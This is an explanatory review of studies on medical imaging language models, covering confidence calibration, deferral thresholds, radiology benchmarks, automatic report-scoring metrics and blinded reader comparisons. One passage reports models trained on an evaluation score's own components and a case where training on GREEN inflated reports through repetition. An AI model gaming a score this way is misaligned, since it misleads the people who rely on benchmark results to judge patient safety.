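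Models can also be overconfident when their errors are dangerous. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer simulated patients' questions about written radiology reports and rate their own confidence out of 10. Of its own answers that contained clinically significant misinformation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 61.5% at 8 or higher, compared with 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok. Readers may not be able to correct for this. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better explanations from a model also made readers more likely to accept its wrong suggestions.

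### A confidence threshold for brain scans

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested thresholds on brain MRI. They gave eight open models 1,206 slices from 150 people treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. The models had to report whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

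The researchers then tried every possible threshold and recorded the highest coverage that kept the selective risk within a set limit. The table shows results for four of the models on the patients' slices, 70% of which had an abnormality.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average confidence | Coverage, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 92–94% | 0 | 24% | 48% |
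| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 60% | 95–96% | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 57% | 80–81% | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma (4B) | 42% | 81% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight models met the 5% limit at any threshold, even though choosing the threshold after seeing which answers were right gave them an advantage. The researchers based the reference standard on outlines made on several types of MRI, so some abnormalities may not have been visible on the single slice that a model received. But the four models in the table still did not meet the limit when the test included only large lesions and normal slices far from any lesion.

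The main problem was that confidence depended more on which answer the model gave than on whether the answer was right. Across patients and volunteers, Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it incorrectly reported one. When it answered "no", its average confidence was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong.

Confidence of this kind can still appear informative. If c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) splits into two parts:

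Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + covariance within each answer

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. Among the patients, about 83% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were right, compared with 44% of its "no" answers, so its greater confidence in "yes" seemed justified. Among the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, so the same greater confidence in "yes" made its wrong answers more confident than its right ones. The link between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models.

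A threshold chosen at a cancer centre could therefore fail badly where few patients have tumours. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated that 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong with the patients' mix of slices, but 81% would be wrong if only one slice in ten had an abnormality. Testing only on healthy people would also be misleading. Two models met the 20% limit on the volunteers without handing any slices to a human, but they were among those that missed the most abnormalities in patients.

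Confidence was a poor indicator of difficult cases. The models found only 3–46% of the smallest lesions, but their average confidence on slices with these lesions was almost the same as on slices with large ones.

### Setting the threshold with local cases

A hospital could choose its threshold using its own cases. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied how many answers the hospital could then accept without review. The study compared nine ways of estimating confidence in five open models, including asking the model how confident it is, using the probabilities of the words in its answer, and training a small classifier (a "probe") on its internal activations. A threshold was accepted only if a statistical test on labelled questions showed, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on similar questions would stay below a set limit.

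With its own threshold, set using about 1,000 labelled questions on X-rays, CT and MRI, each of the three most accurate models could answer 48–55% of new questions within a 20% error limit. A single threshold shared by all five models covered at most 11.5%. No shared threshold met a 10% limit, and no threshold of either kind met a 5% limit. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call these limits illustrative, and few hospitals would accept a 20% error rate.

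The best-calibrated estimator (ECE 3.1%) covered only 7.6% of answers with a shared threshold. Simple word probabilities, which aren't meant to be calibrated, covered 11.5%. Coverage depends on how few errors remain among the most confident answers, whereas ECE averages over all answers.

Labelled cases can also be used to retrain the confidence estimator, which leaves fewer for testing the threshold. Using half of 1,000 questions for retraining raised one probe's shared coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500 questions, retraining could reduce coverage. One model's coverage was 48.7% when all 500 were used for the threshold and 5.1% when half were used for retraining. Skipping the local test is riskier still, since a fixed cut-off of 0.8 exceeded the 20% error limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, estimator and question set where it accepted any answers.

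Confidence is also a poor indicator of whether a model used the image. On one set of questions, none of the trained probes assigned lower confidence to answers that stayed the same when an unrelated picture replaced the scan. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models which used chest X-rays were, on average, less confident in correct answers that depended on the area showing the finding than in correct answers that did not. A high confidence threshold could therefore favour the shortcuts described in the previous section.

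### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India created Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) to test models on difficult diagnoses. Models' accuracy on the exam has improved rapidly, and the second version also tests their confidence.

| Date | Test | Radiologists | Trainees | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Accuracy on 50 cases | 83% | 45% | GPT-5, 30% |
| November 2025 | Accuracy on the same 50 cases | 83% | 45% | Gemini 3 Pro, 51% |
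| Mid-2026 | Confidence-weighted score on 200 cases | 988.7 of 2,000 | Not reported | Claude Fable 5, 758 of 2,000 |

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays, CTs and MRIs that were hard to read but had a single clear diagnosis. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per image, without any patient history. A partly correct answer earned half a mark. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason raised its accuracy through the API only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

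The prompt told the models to give only a diagnosis, with no statement of uncertainty, so the test could not show whether any of them would have declined to give one. GPT-5's written reasoning suggests that it sometimes settled on a diagnosis too early. In a case of Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation, it chose a different disease and added "no further explanations needed".

Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro had become the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees. It scored 51% through Google's web interface and averaged 57% through the API. The comparison used only 50 cases and four trainees, so the exact size of its lead over the trainees is uncertain, but its gain of more than 20 points over GPT-5 is large.

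RadLE 2.0 tested 16 models, letting them answer "I don't know" and asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points for 200 cases, so a model can gain or lose at most 10 points per case. Claude Fable 5's score of 758 is therefore about 38% of the maximum points, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly.

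Different models led on different measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the experts, Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over. Three invented models that give every answer with full confidence show how this can happen:

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy over all 200 cases | Score | Error rate when it answers |
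|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 | 40% |
| D | 95 | 25 | 80 | 47.5% | 700 | 21% |
| E | 78 | 12 | 110 | 39% | 660 | 13% |

Model C is the most accurate, but it loses 800 points for its 80 wrong answers. Model D has the best score. Model E scores slightly lower but makes fewer errors when it answers. Model E could rank first on handover, which combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain cases to a human.

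If p is the probability that a fully confident answer is right, its expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p) points, which is above zero only when p is above 50%. Many of the open and medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong, and the CRASH Lab noted that several models would have scored much higher by declining more often. A hospital might want a harsher rule. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right one earned, the expected score would be above zero only when p was above 90%.

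Clinicians can be overconfident too. Gueta's Hebrew article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026) reports on an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained highly confident.

Giving a model a way to decline doesn't ensure that it will decline when it should. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models the option "none of the above" when the mammogram was blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photo. On questions about how suspicious the image was for cancer, InternVL and Qwen chose this option in 75–100% of cases. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma hardly ever did. The problem also appears outside medicine. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 on general image questions, and no set-up closed even half the gap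 to human experts, whose level was extrapolated from other human scores rather than measured.

### Submitting the same image again

A doctor who submits the same scan to a model twice may get two different diagnoses. Datta and colleagues ran each model three times on the first version of RadLE and compared the scores. Agreement between runs, measured by average kappa, was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.61 for o3, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.41 for Grok 4 and about 0 for Claude Opus 4.1.

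Two different wrong diagnoses both earn zero and count as agreement, so the answers may have varied more than the marks did. Claude Opus 4.1 was right only 1% of the time, so its marks were almost always the same. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and can be close to 0 in such a case, so its kappa does not show that the model was unusually erratic. Settings may also have changed between runs, because the models ran in web apps where the company can change them.

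Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 in three runs through the API. Datta and colleagues describe these results as stable, but the 4-mark difference between the lowest and highest scores means that at least four of the 50 cases received different marks. The number could be higher, because gains in some cases can offset losses in others.

*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) tested models repeatedly on 106 multiple-choice questions about brain and spine images. Expert neuroradiologists averaged 91.5%, which was 23.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5 and 21.7 points higher than Gemini 2.5. Newer models were more accurate than their predecessors but not always more consistent, and a stable average did not mean that individual answers were stable. A model could in principle miss 32 questions in one run and a completely different 32 in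 the next. Its average would be the same, but 64 answers would have changed between right and wrong. The section on treatment advice based on images covers inconsistency in surgical planning for scoliosis.

A question that a model answers differently from run to run is probably one to hand to a human. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the study by Byun and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's average confidence, measured by agreement among its answers, was 94%, but its accuracy was only 60.5%. Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers more repeatable but not more accurate, and it removes the variation that helps identify questions to hand over.

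### Confidence in written reports

A report can contain both right and wrong statements, so researchers have tried to estimate confidence for whole reports and for single sentences. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on chest X-ray reports generated by MedGemma. They measured correctness with GREEN, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that compares the generated report with the radiologist's.

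| Method for whole reports | ECE | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its confidence | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Average the probabilities of the words | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Generate several reports and compare them | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Ask the model whether its report is true | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Train a classifier on the model's activations | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

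ConRad is the researchers' own method. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model to state its confidence after the report, or after each sentence. For a sentence, the reward is proportional to

f log(p) + (1 − f) log(1 − p)

where p is the stated confidence and f is 1 if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. Honest confidence earns the highest average reward. If 40% of a certain kind of sentence are right, stating 40% earns an average of −0.67 (using natural logarithms), while stating 90% earns −1.42.

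The results for single sentences were weaker. ConRad lowered the ECE from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised the AUC from 0.558 to 0.633, which is still not far above chance. The radiologists' reports supported 42% of the 6,317 sentences and 56% of the 2,106 with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Even among the 53 sentences with a confidence of 10, more than a third had no support. Some unsupported sentences may have been true findings that the radiologist left out, but the rate is too high to leave high-confidence sentences unchecked. Deleting every sentence with a confidence below 8 would also remove most of the correct content, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences instead.

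Three raters also judged 50 of the reports sentence by sentence. ConRad's confidence predicted whether a majority would accept every sentence in a report with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the untrained model. The paper describes its report-level scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, but this overstates the result because an AUC of 0.61 is close to chance (0.5).

Other methods leave the report-writing model unchanged. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) trains a second model to estimate the probability that each sentence is correct, given the X-ray and the clinical context. The software that produces its training labels is right only 80% of the time on its own test. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses agreement among repeated reports, along with labelled cases, to decide which reports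 to accept at a chosen level of risk.

Confidence scores for individual sentences cannot flag an omission, however well calibrated they are. A low score for the whole report could prompt a radiologist to check the case again, but it would not indicate where to look.

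## Automatic scores for generated reports

Most published results on report writing are automatic scores, because radiologists cannot read enough reports. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 24 models wrote reports on 10,000 chest X-ray examinations. At two minutes per report, a radiologist would need 8,000 hours to check all 240,000. Software can score them in days, and developers can rerun it after every change to a model or use the score as a reward in training.

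Nearly all of these scores compare the model's report (the candidate) with the report that a radiologist wrote on the same examination (the reference).

### What each score compares

The oldest scores measure word overlap. BLEU comes from machine translation, and the version common in radiology is

BLEU-2 = brevity penalty × √(p₁ × p₂)

where p₁ is the share of the candidate's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order. Both scores give "the" as much weight as "no".

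CheXbert F1 compares diagnoses instead of words. CheXbert is software that reads a report and fills in 14 labels, such as pleural effusion and pneumothorax. If TP is the number of labels that are positive in both reports, FP the number positive only in the candidate and FN the number positive only in the reference, then

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

This is the same F1 as before, written with counts instead of precision and recall. It doesn't measure the side, size or position of a finding, or anything outside the 14 labels.

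Researchers calculate the F1 score over a whole test set, and the result depends heavily on how they average it across labels. Suppose a model has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives for effusion (F1 = 0.90), but 1 true positive, 1 false positive and 9 false negatives for fracture (F1 = 0.17). The macro average gives each label equal weight and comes to 0.53. The micro average pools the counts first, so the more common finding dominates, and comes to 0.86. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) lists label scores for 12 models on MIMIC-CXR, but could not establish which average the developers had used for six of them. Among the models with a known macro average, the best score rose only from 0.276 in 2020 to 0.359 in 2025.

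RadGraph F1 compares reports in more detail. Its software extracts entities (observations and body parts), marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and records relations such as "effusion, located at, pleural". The score is the overlap between the two reports' entities and relations. Entities must match word for word, so "heart" and "cardiac" count as different.

The newest scores use a language model as the judge. GREEN has the model list the findings on which the reports agree and the clinically significant errors, in six categories that include false findings, omissions, and wrong location or severity. Then

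GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

and the score is 0 if nothing matches. RadFact, which Microsoft introduced with MAIRA-2, splits both reports into single-finding phrases. A language model checks whether the reference supports each of the candidate's phrases, which gives precision, and whether the candidate supports each of the reference's, which gives recall.

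### A worked example

Take this invented reference: "There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. The heart is normal in size."

- Candidate A: "There is a small left pleural effusion. There is a pneumothorax. The heart is normal in size."
- Candidate B: "Minor fluid around the left lung. Pneumothorax absent. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged."

Candidate A changes one word and could lead to an unnecessary chest drain. Candidate B is correct. The scores below apply if the software and the language models recognise every finding.

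| Score | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.91 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.67 | 1 |
| CheXbert F1, 5 labels | 1 | 1 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1 |
| RadFact F1 | 0.67 | 1 |

In candidate A, 16 of the 17 words and 14 of the 16 word pairs match the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is √(16/17 × 14/16) = 0.91. Candidate B shares three words with the reference ("the", "left" and "pneumothorax") but no word pairs, so its score is zero.

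RadGraph F1 does register the reversed negation, because pneumothorax changes from absent to present. But the other seven of the eight entities and all five relations still match, so the average of the two F1 scores is (0.875 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.94. Candidate B matches two of eight entities and no relations.

Candidate A has two matched findings and one significant error, so its GREEN score is 2/3. Its CheXbert F1 with 14 labels is also 2/3, since one of its two positive labels is false. But many papers use only five labels (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion), which leave out pneumothorax, so the dangerous report gets a perfect score.

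### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

Researchers usually test a score by checking whether it ranks reports as radiologists do. ReXVal, the best-known dataset for this, has 50 chest X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 reports. Researchers measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of report pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

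In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the findings from both reports, match them and grade each difference by urgency. On ReXVal, they report a tau of 0.79 for this score, also called RadMatch, and 0.63 for GREEN, compared with 0.81 between radiologists.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that longer reports contain more errors, and that length alone correlates with the radiologists' error counts (tau 0.55). A fairer test compares only reports on the same X-ray. The table shows how often each score ranked the report with fewer errors higher in these comparisons, excluding ties. Chance is 50%.

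| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42% | 49% | 45% |
| ROUGE-L | 46% | 52% | 50% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67% | 50% | 65% |
| RadFact | 77% | 56% | 73% |
| GREEN | 71% | 69% | 74% |
| CRIMSON | 78% | 69% | 77% |

CRIMSON, another language-model judge, weights abnormal findings by their clinical significance. Word-overlap scores do no better than chance, and even the best scores are wrong on about one pair in four. RadGraph F1 and RadFact were also close to chance on omissions, which a radiologist checking a draft is more likely to miss.

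ReXVal has its own weakness, because its candidates are real reports on other patients rather than reports written by a model. The researchers retrieved them because they scored well on one of four older metrics. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of model-written reports. GREEN reached a tau of 0.45 on the 100 reports in RadEvalX, but 0.18 on the 624 in RadEvalExpert. On RadEvalExpert, RadGraph F1 reached 0.01, and counting the findings in the two reports being compared, without checking whether any were right, reached 0.26. RadMatch did much better than GREEN, with 0.45 on a subset of 200.

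Disagreement among radiologists limits how well any score can do. Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists count the errors in 300 CT reports. Agreement between their counts, measured by tau, was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for clinically significant ones. RadMatch reached 0.45 on the significant errors, so it roughly matched the experts, although they did not agree much with each other. Using a stronger model as the judge may not help, since RadMatch showed no clear gain with GPT-6 Astra over open models that run on consumer graphics cards.

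### One radiologist's report as the truth

A score that compares two texts cannot show which of them is right about the image. Suppose the X-ray in the worked example also shows a lung nodule that the radiologist overlooked. If the judge counts the nodule as a significant false finding, a candidate that reports it along with the other three findings gets a GREEN score of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, while a candidate that reports only the other three gets 1.

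Such gaps were common in the trainees' reports studied in *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026). The paper collected 255 changes that senior radiologists had made to trainees' reports on 50 emergency abdominal CTs. Of these, 171 added something the trainee had left out, and only 55 corrected a mistake. If the trainees' reports were the references, a model would lose marks for including the same additions. Most of the 255 changes had negligible clinical impact, though. Signed reports probably have fewer gaps, since some of the trainees' reports were quick overnight readings.

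Automatic scores can depend on the reference report's style as well as its content. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, for example by shortening the list of normal findings or adding headings. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewrites and found that only six differed from the originals in a way that could change treatment.

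The rewrites nevertheless changed the scores considerably. One model's report missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but was right about several normal findings. GREEN gave it 0.833, which fits five matched findings and one error. When the reference summed up the normal findings in a single phrase, the judge matched none of them, and the same report scored 0.

Style also affected which model scored higher. With the original MIMIC-CXR references, the model Libra scored significantly higher than CheXOne, another model, on RadCliQ, which combines several of the older scores. CheXOne was significantly ahead with six of the 12 rewrites and Libra with two, and they tied with the other four. A small lead on such a score may only mean that a model's writing style resembles that of the radiologists in the test set. CRIMSON was the most stable of the main scores, partly because it ignores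 normal findings.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a related problem with a RadGraph-based score, which worked poorly when the reference reports were heavily structured. Harrison.ai considers its language-model judge more representative for such reports, but the company has an interest in the result because it is choosing among scores for its own product.

### Scoring against the image

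RadRef, the score that Schwartz and colleagues developed, needs no reference report, so it could be used to check a model's draft before a radiologist has written a report.

1. MedGemma (27B) looks at the X-ray and answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings, such as "Is there an effusion?" and "Is the chest free of effusion?" Averaging the answers gives a belief between 0 and 1, and a model that says "yes" to both ends up near 0.5.
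2. A second model describes the X-ray five times without being asked about any finding. If it mentions a finding in four of the five descriptions, the belief is at least 0.8.
3. A language model sorts the 69 findings into those the draft reports, those it denies and those it does not mention.
4. With a belief of b, reporting a finding earns b − 0.75, denying it earns 0.25 − b, and not mentioning it earns 0.

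If the belief in an effusion is 0.8, reporting it adds 0.05 to the score and denying it subtracts 0.55. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the examination and to beliefs far from 0.5. It then divides the total by the highest total possible for any report on that X-ray.

On ReXVal, RadRef scored the better report higher in 73% of pairs, about as often as GREEN, and in 70% when only omissions counted. The 73% excludes ties, which made up 38% of pairs. Counting ties as half right lowers it to 64%.

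Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark errors in two reports on each of 100 other X-rays, one written by a radiologist and one by a model. RadRef ranked the two reports in the same order as the radiologists in 63% of cases. When the researchers ranked only the model-written reports by omissions, neither RadRef nor any reference-based score agreed with the second radiologist significantly better than chance.

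RadRef avoids the reference report's mistakes but adds those of the model that reads the image. When the small version of MedGemma read the images, agreement on ReXVal fell to 43%, worse than chance. In a separate set of 500 examinations, 23% of the radiologists' reports scored lower than a blank report, which gets zero. The larger MedGemma also missed many pneumothoraces in Kale and Bajwa's test, so RadRef may sometimes raise a draft's score for wrongly ruling one out. RadRef does not assess a finding's side, severity or change over time.

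Blank reports are a problem for other scores too. On 150 examinations, BERTScore, which compares the two texts' word vectors, rated a blank report higher than MAIRA-2's in 91% of cases. CRIMSON did so in 55%, probably in part because it ignores normal findings, so a blank report on a normal chest loses no points.

### Repeatability and calibration of automatic judges

A language-model judge can give the same report different scores on different days. Huang and colleagues scored 50 pairs of reports five times with several judges. One of these was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that one report supports, contradicts or does not address a statement from the other.

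| Judge | Setting | Pairs with the same score in all five runs | Typical tau between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Always the most probable word | 100% | 1.00 |
| RadFact | Temperature 0 | 88% | 0.93 |
| RadMatch | Temperature 0 | 82% | 0.97 |
| RadMatch | Temperature 1 | 10% | 0.66 |
| Jev | One question per statement | 0% | 0.99 |

Jev's scores always varied a little, but the ranking hardly changed. The comparison favours Jev, because the researchers split the reports into statements once and reused them, whereas the other judges started over each time. RadMatch's ranking changed substantially at a temperature of 1, the default in the software they used. Corbière and colleagues found that RadMatch's overall agreement with radiologists varied by at most 0.017 over five runs, though individual scores may have varied more. Papers should therefore state the judge's version and temperature.

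GREEN's perfect repeatability did not make it accurate, since these reports came from RadEvalExpert, where it agreed poorly with the experts.

Calibration matters when a judge's probabilities are used to decide which sentences to check. On sentences with deliberately inserted errors, Jev's expected calibration error was 0.124, and recalibration reduced it to 0.008. Jev distinguished unchanged sentences from those altered to report a present finding as absent with an AUC of 0.977, but at a threshold of 50% it still missed 8% of the altered sentences.

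Error counts for whole reports were less reliable. A version of Jev that asks more questions estimated an average of 8.5 errors per report where it gave its highest scores, while experts had counted 5.3. RadMatch also exaggerated how many errors were clinically significant. Radiologists who reviewed its decisions on 60 examinations confirmed 94% of the errors it counted, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 it called clinically significant. Both tools are better suited to ranking models than to estimating how many dangerous errors a report contains.

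### The ReXrank leaderboard

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set up ReXrank, a public leaderboard, so that developers would test chest X-ray models on the same examinations with the same scores. It uses the public datasets MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus, as well as ReXGradient, which has 10,000 examinations from 67 American sites. Models that write only findings are ranked separately from those that also write an impression. In September 2026, the findings-only list had 29 models and the other had nine.

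ReXrank shows eight scores but ranks models by 1/RadCliQ, inverted because RadCliQ is lower for better reports. RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert label similarity and RadGraph F1. In the worked example, BLEU and RadGraph F1 were both higher for the dangerous report.

A single overall score can be misleading, as the competition that Zhang, Acosta and colleagues ran on this leaderboard shows. On ReXGradient, a model called MoERad-IU had the highest 1/RadCliQ, 1.018, just ahead of MedVersa's 1.008. It led because its reports on normal examinations, which scored 2.061, were much like those radiologists write. On abnormal examinations it scored 0.755 and ranked only 13th on another score.

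With GPT-4o as the judge, 92% of MAIRA-2's reports on normal X-rays were free of significant errors. On abnormal X-rays, the figure for the best model, MedVersa, was 43%. Rankings also varied between hospitals. MedVersa came first at several but between 17th and 20th at three others.

Microsoft Research's UniRG-CXR led the leaderboard in February 2026. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* reports that it led on all four test sets and beat the previous best 1/RadCliQ by more than 50% on ReXGradient and IU X-ray. However, its training reward included all four components of RadCliQ, so part of that lead may come from optimizing for the score itself. Corbière and colleagues cite an earlier case in which training on GREEN made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. UniRG-CXR also improved on a score that was not in its reward, and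 radiologists preferred its reports to those of three other models, so its gain is probably real but smaller than the leaderboard suggests.

For patients with an earlier X-ray, the same paper includes a baseline that copies the old report unchanged. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma scored barely higher than this baseline, while UniRG-CXR scored clearly higher.

Corbière and colleagues used another baseline, a fixed normal report for every patient, and counted significant errors with RadMatch. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 errors per examination. Three of the ten models tested did significantly better, with between 2.08 (CheXagent-2) and 2.28 (MAIRA-2). On IU X-ray, where most examinations are normal, the best model had 0.37 errors and the fixed report had 0.38, so a high score on that set is very weak evidence that a model can find disease.

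CT models did far worse. In 38 of 41 tests they made significantly more errors than the fixed normal report, because they added more false findings than true ones. One model, Merlin, mentioned a hysterectomy in 86% of its reports on patients whose reference reports described a prostate. Gaps in the references probably don't explain all of these errors. On one of the four CT sets, 43% of the unsupported findings would have to be discounted before even the most favourable result matched a report written without looking at the scan, and on another, 69% would.

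## Blinded comparisons with radiologists' reports

In a reader study, radiologists grade reports while looking at the X-ray itself, so a model is not penalized for mentioning something the original radiologist missed. The most useful studies also include the original radiologists' reports and hide who or what wrote each one. These studies are the most direct test of whether a model's unedited report is as good as a radiologist's, but they take a lot of experts' time, and most cover only chest X-rays.

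### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

The study by Lim and colleagues, which provided the human error rates in the first section, is the most detailed of these comparisons. The researchers started with 1,037 adults who had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day, and kept the 478 who had fever, chills or respiratory symptoms and a suitable report. Three chest radiologists rated six reports on each X-ray, one from the hospital's radiologists and five from models, in random order and without knowing the source. Each source received 1,434 ratings (478 × 3).

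The readers gave each report a RADPEER score and decided whether it was acceptable as written or after minor edits. They also noted hallucinations, in the narrow sense given in the first section, and rated the clarity of the language out of 5. The table shows the share of clarity ratings that were 4 or 5.

| Measure | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
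| Unacceptable, clinically significant miss (3b) | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
| Any clinically significant miss (2b or 3b) | 30.3% | 20.3% | 27.9% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 57.1% |
| Acceptable with minor edits at most | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Acceptable as written | 43.5% | 58.2% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
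| Clear language | 78.1% | 82.9% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Median length in words | 5 | 10 | 275 | 19 | 46 | 32 |

AIRead had fewer significant misses and more acceptable reports than the hospital's radiologists, but raters still wanted some editing in about four in ten ratings of its reports. Among the four open models, MedGemma came closest to the radiologists. Its 3b rate was slightly but significantly higher than theirs, but its combined 2b and 3b rate was not significantly different. The other three models did significantly worse than the radiologists on both measures.

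Clear language was a poor guide to accuracy. Lingshu's reports were among the clearest but had by far the most dangerous misses. Lingshu did not report a large right-sided pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. MedGemma reported it but also listed tumour, infection and fluid as explanations for what was plainly lung compressed by the trapped air.

The hallucinations included comparisons with earlier images (MAIRA-2 and Lingshu) and a conversation with the patient's physician (MedVersa). AIRead may have produced so few partly because of its design. According to the supplement by Lim and colleagues, its image encoder first sorts suspicious areas into 61 categories of finding and passes the results to the language model. This probably makes hallucinations less likely. MedGemma and MedVersa were trained to write chest X-ray reports mainly on MIMIC-CXR, where most reports refer to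 an earlier examination.

### Checking the reports against CT

After the readers had finished, chest radiologists reviewed the CTs for 15 kinds of abnormality, and software extracted the same findings from the reports. The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent, for four common findings.

| Finding (patients who had it) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
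|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (257) | 61 / 85 | 78 / 71 | 77 / 48 | 51 / 83 | 39 / 87 | 16 / 89 |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43 / 97 | 68 / 92 | 72 / 75 | 44 / 91 | 48 / 97 | 21 / 90 |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21 / 97 | 37 / 87 | 27 / 83 | 7 / 98 | 4 / 98 | 1 / 99 |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21 / 98 | 87 / 78 | 73 / 81 | 72 / 86 | 69 / 87 | 87 / 62 |

AIRead found more disease than the radiologists but also raised more false alarms. The trade-off was good for pleural effusion, where it found 51 more cases and raised 15 more false alarms. It found 18 more cases of nodules with 35 more false alarms, and 49 more enlarged hearts with 82 more false alarms. For lung opacity, the sum of sensitivity and specificity was about the same for AIRead (148) and the radiologists (146), so AIRead reported opacities more readily but was not much better at identifying which patients had one.

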